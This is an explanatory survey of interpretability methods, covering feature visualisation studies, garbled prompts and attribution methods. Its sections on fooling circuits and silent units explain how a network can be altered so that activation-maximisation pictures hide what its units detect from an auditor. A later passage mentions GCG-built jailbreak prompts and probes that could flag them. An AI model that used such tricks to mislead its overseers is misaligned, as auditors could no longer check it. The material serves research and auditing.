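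Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with constructed pictures, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 confirmed the result, and experts did no better than laypeople in it.

So people do learn something about real photographs from constructed pictures. But the test was easy, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. It also favoured photographs as references, because they and the correct answer were all top-ranked images from the same collection. A participant could match one dog to another without knowing which part of the dog mattered.

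Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another weakness in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what excites it. Participants' accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% on units from the classifier ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from a vision transformer, because participants could still reject whichever new photograph resembled the weakly exciting references. Some of the accuracy in these tests therefore comes from elimination, and the amount varies between networks.

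Elimination doesn't fully explain why photographs did better, though. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants one strongly exciting picture and no weakly exciting ones, participants were still more accurate with photographs (73%) than with constructed images (65%).

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than constructed pictures did for every network. For two of the networks, they then made the task harder by using new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were constructed pictures.

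This result weakens the case for constructed pictures more than the original ten-point gap does. A photograph at the 99th percentile excites the unit more than 99% of photographs do, yet people who had studied the constructed pictures could hardly recognise it. Top dataset examples have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they too come from the extreme end of the range.

Constructed pictures might still be better at showing which part of an image matters, such as a dog's eyes or its fur. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square patch. In one copy they placed the patch where it lowered the channel's activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel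 more.

| Task (Inception V1) | Photographs as references | Constructed pictures | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| The same, with a single reference | 73% | 65% | – |
| Choose between two covered copies | 66–67% | about 67% | 60% |

Constructed pictures only matched photographs here, even though this task should have suited them. People with no references scored 60%, perhaps because they assumed that covering the main object would matter most, and neither kind of reference raised that score much.

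The newer experiments by Colin and colleagues don't show whether constructed pictures or photographs are better, because participants saw both together. They do show that people can be confident about a feature (a sparse-autoencoder latent) and still be wrong. Participants described features from six vision transformers and, in a separate task, pointed to where a feature would be active in a new photograph. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest pointing scores and the least agreement between descriptions.

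### A circuit that fools the search

In the human tests, the constructed pictures were at least related to how the units respond to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that they need not be. They modified Inception V1 so that a unit responds to one class in photographs while activation maximisation produces a picture of another class.

Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The aim is a new unit, A, that behaves like F on photographs but like D during the search. The circuit needs three more units. E is a small classifier that looks at the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a constructed picture. The other two, B and C, use its answer to block one of the signals:

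B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C,

where k is a large constant, say 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8 and D = 1, E is 1. Then B = ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and C = ReLU(8 − 0) = 8, so A = 8, the same as F.

The search starts from noise, so E is 0, which makes C 0 and A equal to D. The gradient flows only through D, and each step makes the picture look more like a doughnut. The search never switches to feathers, because E can easily distinguish the picture from a photograph at every stage, from the first noise to the finished image.

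Geirhos and colleagues built this circuit into every unit of the last layer, so that each unit's picture showed a different class from the one the unit detects. In another version, the search produced the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The loss came from E, which classified 99.49% of held-out inputs correctly.

### Silent units

A second trick needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that activation maximisation usually pushes a unit far beyond any activation that photographs produce. To one layer of ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added extra units that stay at zero on all ordinary images. Each adds

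ReLU(g(x) + b)

to the output of an original unit, where g is a new filter and b is a negative offset. Suppose g never exceeds 10 on any photograph. With b = −10, the extra unit always outputs zero on photographs. If the search pushes g to 30, the extra unit adds 20 and can dominate the picture. The new filter partly overlaps with the original one, so a search that raises the original unit's activation also raises g.

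With these additions, all 512 units in the layer produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change at all.

A company could in principle use such tricks to hide what its model does from a regulator who relies on constructed pictures. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will become a realistic threat, and meant the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. An auditor who also looked at the top photographs for unit A would see feathers and notice the mismatch. This defence is incomplete, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate dataset examples too.

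### What a maximum leaves open

The tricks work because two units can have the same maximum and behave differently on every other input. Geirhos and colleagues used this fact to prove a theorem about when constructed pictures are guaranteed to be reliable.

They treat a unit as a function f that takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation, also between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation gives the user the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations. The user then has to predict f(x) for any other input x.

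Always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any network and any way of making predictions, there is another network with the same two extremes for which some prediction is off by at least half the range. The user can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. It doesn't help to know that the network came from ordinary training on data, that f is made of linear pieces, or that f always rises with its inputs.

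Two small functions show the problem:

f₁ = 0.9a + 0.1b and f₂ = 0.1a + 0.9b.

The functions f₁ and f₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1. The guarantee does hold for constant functions and for straight lines in one variable, where two points determine the line.

For linear functions like these, what the maximum reveals depends on which inputs the search allows. If the input vectors have a fixed length, as for the unit with weights (3, 4), the maximum shows how important each component is. No such limit is enough for deep networks, because they can still behave in many different ways between their extremes.

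The theorem is about guarantees, so it allows for the worst possible input x, including images of pure noise. It doesn't rule out good predictions for most photographs, and the human tests show that people can often make them. Top dataset examples don't guarantee good predictions either, because knowing a function's value at nine photographs doesn't determine its value at a tenth.

### Do pictures and photographs activate the same units?

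Ordinary networks don't contain fooling circuits, but they might still process constructed pictures and photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unmodified Inception V1, using pictures built for its output classes. If a constructed cat picture contains the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats.

For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which compares the order of the activations rather than their exact sizes. They did this for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a constructed picture with a photograph of its class. They then put the results on a common scale:

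score = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

A score of 1 means the constructed picture is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is. A score of 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph from another class, such as an aeroplane. If the three correlations were 0.42 for the constructed picture, 0.4 for photographs from different classes and 0.6 for photographs from the same class, the score would be 0.1.

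The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some of that rise is expected, because the search excites a unit in the last layer. The mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects. It might not have mattered much if it had been limited to early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures.

The test does not fully support Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that these pictures do not explain how networks process natural images. The correlation covers every unit in a layer, including many that have little effect on the cat score. A picture that showed only the relevant parts of a cat might score poorly on the test because it lacked the sofas and carpets that cat photographs share. The low scores do show that the network as a whole is in a different state, so a researcher can't assume that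 the picture excites the class unit in the usual way.

Newer methods may do better on such comparisons. Görgün and colleagues, who developed VITAL, compared constructed pictures of five dog breeds with photographs by their activations in the second-to-last layer of a network. Pictures from the Fourier method collapsed onto a single point away from all the photographs, while VITAL's fell among photographs of the right breed. VITAL's result is partly by design, since the method imitates the activations of real photographs. Another method, DeepInversion, also produced pictures that fell among the right photographs, but it was hard to recognise a dog in them, so a picture can produce activations like a photograph's without looking like one to a person.

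### Garbled prompts with ordinary outputs

Language models allow a similar comparison, because a garbled prompt can lead to much the same output as a normal one. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) built such pairs for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model they trained on children's stories. One pair consisted of the normal prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." and a garbled prompt that began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas".

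To build a partner, they sampled continuations d₁, …, dₙ of the normal prompt p* and used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for a prompt p that made

(1/n) Σᵢ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)]

as small as possible. This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two prompts give every continuation the same probability. They kept pairs with a divergence of up to 10, so the outputs were similar but far from identical. At a divergence of 10, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times less likely after the garbled prompt. Over 50 tokens, that would be a factor of about 1.2 per token.

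They then trained probes to distinguish garbled prompts from normal ones using the activations at the last token. The probes were highly accurate even with only a few activations. In a control that compared normal prompts with other normal prompts, accuracy was close to chance. The garbled prompts clearly put the models in an unusual internal state, although the probes may have partly detected unusual final tokens.

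Melamed and colleagues then tested whether the garbled prompts depended on the activations that distinguished them from normal prompts. They set the most distinctive activations to zero, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. This changed the predictions more than zeroing random activations did, but in most layers it affected normal and garbled prompts about equally. In some models, zeroing activations in the first and last layers had a larger effect.

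The researchers did not expect this result, because small changes to the wording disrupt garbled prompts more easily than normal ones. It suggests that the activations that mark a prompt as strange are not a special mechanism that strange prompts rely on. The model may still process the two kinds of prompt differently, since garbled prompts may depend on activations that the probes didn't pick out.

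In the instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, the logit lens showed that the predictions for the two prompts were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and came together again in the last few. A model can therefore produce similar outputs through different intermediate steps. Corentin Kervadec and colleagues had also found in 2023 that machine-generated prompts tended to trigger distinct pathways in two other models.

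These experiments bear only indirectly on activation maximisation, because Melamed and colleagues optimised the prompts to reproduce an output, not to activate a chosen unit. But they show that a difference in activations between strange and ordinary inputs is weak evidence about what produces the output. The same caution applies to the low similarity scores in Inception V1, where nobody intervened on the units that differed.

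### How natural should a constructed input be?

If strange inputs put a network in a strange state, an obvious remedy is to make the inputs more natural. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between choosing images that excite the unit strongly and choosing images that could plausibly occur.

Let p(x) be the probability of an image among natural images, and s(x) the unit's activation. Zhou and colleagues look for a distribution of images that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to p, as measured by KL divergence. The solution is

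q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0, this gives ordinary images. As β grows, strongly exciting images become more common, but an image that could never occur naturally still has probability zero.

Suppose that among 1,000 photographs, 900 give an activation of 0, 90 an activation of 1 and 10 an activation of 2. A dataset search that keeps everything with an activation of at least 1 returns 100 photographs, of which 90 only just qualify. If exp(β) = 10, the formula multiplies the weight of each photograph at 1 by 10 and each photograph at 2 by 100. The three groups then have total weights of 900, 900 and 1,000, so the strongest group makes up 36% of the new distribution, while the photographs at 0 still make up 32%.

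Dataset search thus has its own bias towards images just above the threshold, and a small change in the threshold can change which images it returns. Activation maximisation, by contrast, can produce images that are nothing like natural ones. As a compromise between the two, Zhou and colleagues steer a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, towards images that activate a chosen latent. Like earlier image generators, the diffusion model may add details that the latent doesn't respond to.

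Thompson and colleagues' text-search method, EPO, makes nearly the same trade-off. Its score is the activation minus λ times the average cross-entropy of the prompt. Apart from the first token, this equals

f(t) + (λ/n) log p(t),

where p(t) is the language model's probability for the prompt. The logarithm of Zhou and colleagues' formula, leaving out the constant, is log p(x) + βs(x), so the two objectives rank prompts in the same way if β = n/λ. For a 12-token prompt and λ = 1, β is 12. EPO looks for the single best prompt at each setting, whereas Zhou and colleagues draw varied samples.

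### Does text need to be fluent?

Cardoso and colleagues, who developed ADAPT, question whether fluency is worth pursuing. They argue that people who write jailbreaks need fluent prompts to get past filters that look for gibberish, but a researcher studying a latent faces no such filter. They also argue that a jailbreak can work through many different mechanisms, whereas a search that targets a particular latent is specific from the start. The search does specify which latent to excite, but the earlier layers might still excite it in an unusual way.

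They added a fluency penalty to GCG to see whether it would help the search find stronger prompts by steering it away from dead ends. Larger values of λ led to weaker activations. They also tested whether fluent prompts were easier to interpret, using a rating study of 60 latents with a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the latent's dataset examples). The ratings with λ = 1 were much the same as without a penalty.

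The correlation of 0.645 between activation and clarity also comes from prompts built without a penalty. Most prompts that activated a latent more strongly than its top dataset example got high clarity ratings. So a prompt can be garbled as a sentence and still clearly show the word or topic that activates a latent.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the human tests with images. The raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top dataset examples, so they only had to judge whether a prompt fitted a known pattern, not discover the pattern or predict the latent's response to new text. One rater was also an author of the study. Ten of the 60 latents were included because the search had already beaten their top dataset examples, which may have strengthened the correlation.

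The results also leave open whether fluency sometimes helps. ADAPT, which got the best ratings, applies a fluency penalty, mostly in the later rounds of its search. Cardoso and colleagues tested penalties in GCG but didn't compare ADAPT's ratings with and without its penalty.

### When the strange input is the point

Some questions require inputs that ordinary data don't supply, such as the rare misspelling that activates the "example" neuron, or texts that distinguish a latent's response to law from its response to French.

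A researcher can check whether a neuron's response to a constructed input carries over to ordinary text. If a search found that the neuron responds to "exmaple" in a garbled input, they could replace "example" with "exmaple" in ordinary sentences and record the neuron's activation. If the neuron still responds, its response doesn't depend on the garbled context. If it responds only in that context, the finding is about a particular combination of tokens.

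Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using constructed pictures to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also advise looking at dataset examples alongside the pictures.

What counts as an ordinary input also depends on who uses the model. Anyone can type a garbled prompt into a public chatbot, and attackers use GCG to build prompts that get past a model's refusals. If such a prompt produces harmful instructions, the harm is the same whether or not the model processed it in an unusual way. Melamed and colleagues suggest training a simple probe on the unusual activations to flag optimised jailbreaks before the model has finished processing the prompt.

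## How do changes to an input measure what an output depends on?

Activation maximisation builds an input from scratch, whereas attribution methods start from an existing one, such as a photograph that a classifier has labelled "dog", and score each part by its contribution to the output. To get the scores, attribution methods change the input and compare the outputs. Some use infinitesimal changes, while others make thousands of copies of the input with different parts missing.

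In the formulas, f(x) is the output the researcher wants to explain, such as the score for "dog". The baseline x′ is an input that stands for the absence of every part, such as a black image. All the scores except plain gradients depend on which baseline the researcher chooses.

### Gradients

A gradient map scores each input number xᵢ by the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, so it takes only one forward and one backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps, under the name saliency maps, to outline objects in photographs without training a separate network for the task. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) call gradient maps the most common way to interpret deep networks.

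A gradient can be zero even though removing the part would change the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, but setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem is known as saturation. Probabilities saturate too. The slope of a class's probability p with respect to its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The gradient map of a very confident classifier can therefore be faint everywhere.

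A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear function, this product is exactly how much the output would fall if xᵢ were zero. The product is still 0 where the function saturates, because the gradient there is 0. It can also jump when the output hardly changes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The product is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it.

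### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives input i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average slope along a straight line from x′ (α = 0) to x (α = 1). In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

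A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points, as *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) writes it:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m · Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 points, each requiring one gradient. The exact scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a user can check whether m is large enough by comparing the total of the computed scores with this difference. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the exact scores are both 0.5. Ten points give scores of 0.55, which total 1.1 instead of 1, and a hundred points give scores of 0.505.

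Other paths from the baseline to the input give scores with the same total but may divide that total differently. The straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play the same role in the function.

Shrikumar and colleagues propose DeepLIFT, a remedy that requires less computation. It compares every neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline and propagates the differences through the network in a single backward pass. In the saturated example it also gives a score of 1. But Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function, so the scores partly reflect how each network implements the function.

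### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one part p of the input and leaves the rest alone:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced by the baseline).

A positive score for a part of the input is the amount by which the output falls when that part is removed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the most likely label became "tennis ball" if a ball in the picture stayed visible.

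Their second photograph, of a car with text on it, shows why it helps to change the input as well as record activations. The most active channel in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Someone who looked only at the strongest activation would have wrongly concluded that the output depended most on the text.

Occlusion needs one run for the original input and one for each covered part, so an image divided into a 7 × 7 grid takes 50 runs. The size of the covering square affects how sharp or smooth the map is. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise. It also found regions where covering the image raised the score for a class, which may mean that those regions contain evidence for a different class.

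The result also depends on how the researcher compares the two outputs. Falls in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.10 to 0.01 are both 0.09, but the second is a tenfold drop. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In a photograph of a parachute that a classifier had labelled "balloon", this measure counted the orange fabric as evidence for "balloon" and the ropes as evidence against it.

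### LIME

LIME removes many parts at once, in random combinations, and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies in which a random selection of parts is missing. Write each copy as a list z of ones and zeros, where zᵢ = 1 means that part i is present.
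3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) that is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear function g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ that makes Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, using at most K parts.

The score φᵢ estimates how much part i adds to the output, averaged over copies near the original. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest took less than 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took about 10 minutes on 2016 hardware.

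Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out data contained the same coincidence, so the classifier's accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

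Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues recount another demonstration, in which the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on pictures where wolves always stood in snow and huskies never did. When the classifier labelled a husky "wolf", LIME's explanation highlighted the snow.

LIME can only find effects that removing parts of the input can produce. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch explains the label, because the colour covers the whole image. A linear function may also fit the classifier badly, even close to the original input. The user can measure the misfit on the sampled copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting it with the explanation.

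### Shapley values

The effect of adding a part depends on which other parts are already there. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project, averages over all the possibilities. Imagine starting from the baseline and adding the d parts one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of a part is the average change in output when its turn comes:

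φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S of parts that don't include i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With three parts i, j and k, for example, j is the only part before i in just one of the six orders (j, i, k), so the set {j} has a weight of 1/6.

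An exact calculation for an input with d parts takes 2ᵈ model runs, which is more than a million for 20 parts. A researcher can instead sample random orders of the parts. Each order takes about d runs and gives one estimate for every part.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found another way to calculate the same values. Their Kernel SHAP follows LIME's procedure but gives a copy with s of d parts present the weight

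π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of d. With ten parts, a copy with one part missing, or with only one present, gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five present. With these weights and all possible copies, the linear fit gives exactly the Shapley values. LIME's own weights generally do not.

Lundberg and Lee also prove that, among explanations that add up one score per part, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores sum to the output, absent parts score zero, and a part's score never falls when a change to the model increases that part's effect in some combinations and reduces it in none. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once the researcher has defined v(S), but not how to remove a part. It also assumes that one number per part is enough.

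### What the scores reveal about the four models

The toy models y = a, y = b, AND and OR all output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The table shows the scores for (a, b) at (1, 1). In the last column, d is the number of parts.

| Method | y = a | y = b | AND | OR | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | one forward, one backward |
| Occlusion | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | d + 1 |
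| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 20 to 300 gradients |
| LIME with equal weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | often thousands |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 2ᵈ, fewer with sampling |

Occlusion removes one input at a time and scores it by how much the output drops. Removing either input drops the AND model's output from 1 to 0, so both inputs score 1, and the scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1. The OR model's output stays at 1 because the remaining input is enough, so both inputs score 0. The OR model still depends on its inputs, since removing both takes the output to 0. The same can happen with a photograph of two dogs, if either dog alone is enough for the model to keep its label.

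Shapley values give credit to both redundant inputs. In the OR model, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages ½ over the two orders. In the AND model, the first input adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each also averages ½. The scores are therefore the same whether either input is sufficient alone or both are necessary.

Integrated Gradients also fails to distinguish AND from OR. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes of AND are 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, while those of OR are 1 and then 0, so each input gets ½ for both functions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree on other functions. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the line, while Shapley values give each input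 ½. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

LIME with equal weights fits −¼ + ½a + ½b to AND and ¼ + ½a + ½b to OR. Both fits are off by ¼ on all four input combinations, so the user can tell that no linear function fits either function exactly. For y = a, the fit is exact. The scores change when copies closer to the original get more weight. If each missing input halves a copy's weight, both inputs score ⅔ for AND and ⅓ for OR. As the weights concentrate further on copies close to the original, the scores approach those of occlusion.

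Using occlusion and Shapley values together helps distinguish redundant inputs from inputs the model ignores. A model that always outputs 1 has occlusion scores of (0, 0), just like OR, but its Shapley values are also (0, 0). If removing any single input has no effect but the Shapley values are large, this suggests that the inputs are redundant.

### Measuring interactions

A more direct approach is to score pairs of parts as well as single ones. For two parts, the interaction is

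I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

which is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, and 0 for y = a and y = b. A positive interaction means that the parts do more together than separately, and a negative one that they are at least partly redundant.

On these inputs, AND equals ab and OR equals a + b − ab. Shapley values divide the interaction term ab equally between the two inputs, so each input scores 1/2 for AND and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for OR, which makes the scores the same.

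When an input has more than two parts, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two methods that handle this. The Shapley–Taylor index extends Shapley's averaging from single parts to sets of up to k parts. Integrated Hessians extends Integrated Gradients by integrating second derivatives, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and its scores for all pairs again add up to f(x) − f(x′). Integrated Hessians needs useful second derivatives, so a researcher would have to smooth a ReLU network first, because the network consists of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero.

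A text with 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples that could interact. *SPEX* (2025) makes the search manageable by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses a Fourier transform to write the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of parts. A term changes sign whenever one part of its set is added or removed. The pair's term is ¼ for AND and −¼ for OR, the same size as the error in LIME's linear fit. If most terms are close to zero, an algorithm can find the large ones without testing all 2ᵈ combinations. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX was the first robust method of this kind to work with about 1,000 parts.

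Noise also affects the Fourier form less than the formula for I. For a set of ten parts, the formula for I adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if their errors are independent, the typical error in the result is about 32 times that in a single output. A Fourier term averages outputs, which reduces the error.

### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

In August 2026, the researcher Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, proposed another way to separate responses that look alike as single numbers. The method starts with a pair of inputs, x⁺ and x⁻, that differ in one respect, such as a photograph with and without a certain patch. It reveals both gradually from the same uninformative starting point, for instance a heavily blurred image. At each stage t, from 0 to 1, it records the difference

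r(t) = f(x⁺(t)) − f(x⁻(t)).

The final difference, d = r(1), is what occlusion measures. DECAF uses it to sort the differences at all the stages:

- **Evidence:** d is at least as large as a chosen threshold, and r(t) has the same sign as d.
- **Contradiction:** d reaches the threshold, but r(t) has the opposite sign.
- **Fragility:** d is below the threshold, so r(t) has no clear final effect to agree or disagree with.

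Averaged over all stages, the three add up to the average size of r(t). The method needs no gradients, and with nine stages and two inputs it takes 18 model runs.

We can see what the sorting adds in the toy models by comparing x⁺ = (1, 1) with x⁻ = (0, 1), which differ only in a. If we reveal both from (0, 0) by scaling them up, the response r(t) is t for y = a, 0 for y = b, and ReLU(2t − 1) for AND. For OR, it rises to ½ halfway and returns to 0 at the end.

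| Model | Final difference d | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| y = b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

The AND and OR models have the same average response, but their responses fall into different categories. The OR model also differs from y = b, although removing a has no final effect in either. "Fragility" is a misleading name for this case because the OR model is stable and has a second input that can produce the same output. Lei You cautions that fragility can have several causes, which the score alone doesn't identify.

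None of the toy models produces contradiction. Contradiction would occur if, for example, a background raised the score for "cow" in a blurred picture but lowered it in the clear one. Across 30 small models, some trained so that an object's colour had the opposite effect against a different wall, contradiction had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how often the models' labels swapped, compared with −0.04 for the total response.

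A larger test used 72 image classifiers and pairs of photographs showing the same object on different backgrounds. Lei You compared 8,289 sets of cases whose total responses differed by at most 5%. In 96.4% of them, the largest of the three components matched a behaviour the model actually showed, compared with 35.0% for the total response. The 35.0% is a weak baseline, because a single total can't indicate which of three kinds of response it contains.

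More demanding comparisons had mixed results. The final difference alone was slightly better than evidence at finding cases where a new background disrupted the prediction. It ranked a disrupted case above an undisrupted one 96% of the time, against 93% for evidence. Fragility was more useful. Among pairs with almost no final difference, it ranked those that reacted to other background corruptions above those that did not 88% of the time, whereas the total response did worse than chance.

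DECAF can also score image patches, as other attribution methods do. When the test deleted patches the same way DECAF does, scores from nine stages had a rank correlation of 0.379 with the measured effects, compared with 0.371 for scores from the final difference alone. When the test changed the patches differently, the correlations were 0.406 with nine stages and 0.324 with the final difference alone. The intermediate stages therefore add little to the predictions unless the test changes patches differently from DECAF.

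### Tracing an answer to its context

A language model often answers from a long context, such as a question with several retrieved documents. To find out which passage an answer depends on, a researcher can keep the answer Y fixed and remove passages one at a time:

φᵢ = log p(Y | whole context) − log p(Y | context without passage i).

For each removal, the model only has to calculate the probability of its original answer, which takes a single run, rather than write a new one. If the answer has a probability of 0.2 with a passage and 0.002 without it, the passage scores ln 100, or about 4.6.

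Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four current methods, which mostly adapt the procedures used for images:

- **ContextCite** removes random combinations of passages and fits a linear model with few non-zero scores, as LIME does.
- **AttriBoT** approximates the effects of single removals at a lower cost.
- **TracLLM** combines single removals with a search that narrows down the relevant passages in a long context.
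- **TokenShapley** scores individual tokens by combining Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples.

Redundancy is common in retrieved documents, which often repeat the same fact. Trinh and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model gained from the full context, then how much of that gain it kept with only the top-ranked passage and how much it lost without that passage. When TokenShapley ranked the passages for Llama 3 8B, the model kept 46% of the gain with the top passage alone, but lost only 6% when that passage was removed. Other passages could evidently supply most of the same information.

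Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that a passage shouldn't get extra credit for repetition. Their score, RISE, is based on how much information a passage gives about the output beyond what the rest of the context gives. They give the example of a person who asks for directions and hears the same advice twice, and argue that the first adviser should get the credit and the second almost none.

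The formula doesn't do this. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact copies both score zero, because each is superfluous given the other. Occlusion gives the same result for the OR model. The proof also conflicts with another of their results, that adding a redundant passage leaves the other passages' scores unchanged. If someone pastes in a second copy of the only relevant passage, the original's score falls to zero. RISE can show which passages are irreplaceable, but someone using it to look for the source of an answer could find none.

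### Facts the model already knows

A passage can also be redundant with the model's own knowledge. If it states a fact that the model learned in training, removing it may not change the answer, so the passage may score close to zero even though it supports the answer. To study this, Trinh and colleagues trained models further on a set of documents and compared the rankings of passages before and after. For Llama 3 8B, the similarity between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43 across the four methods, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most.

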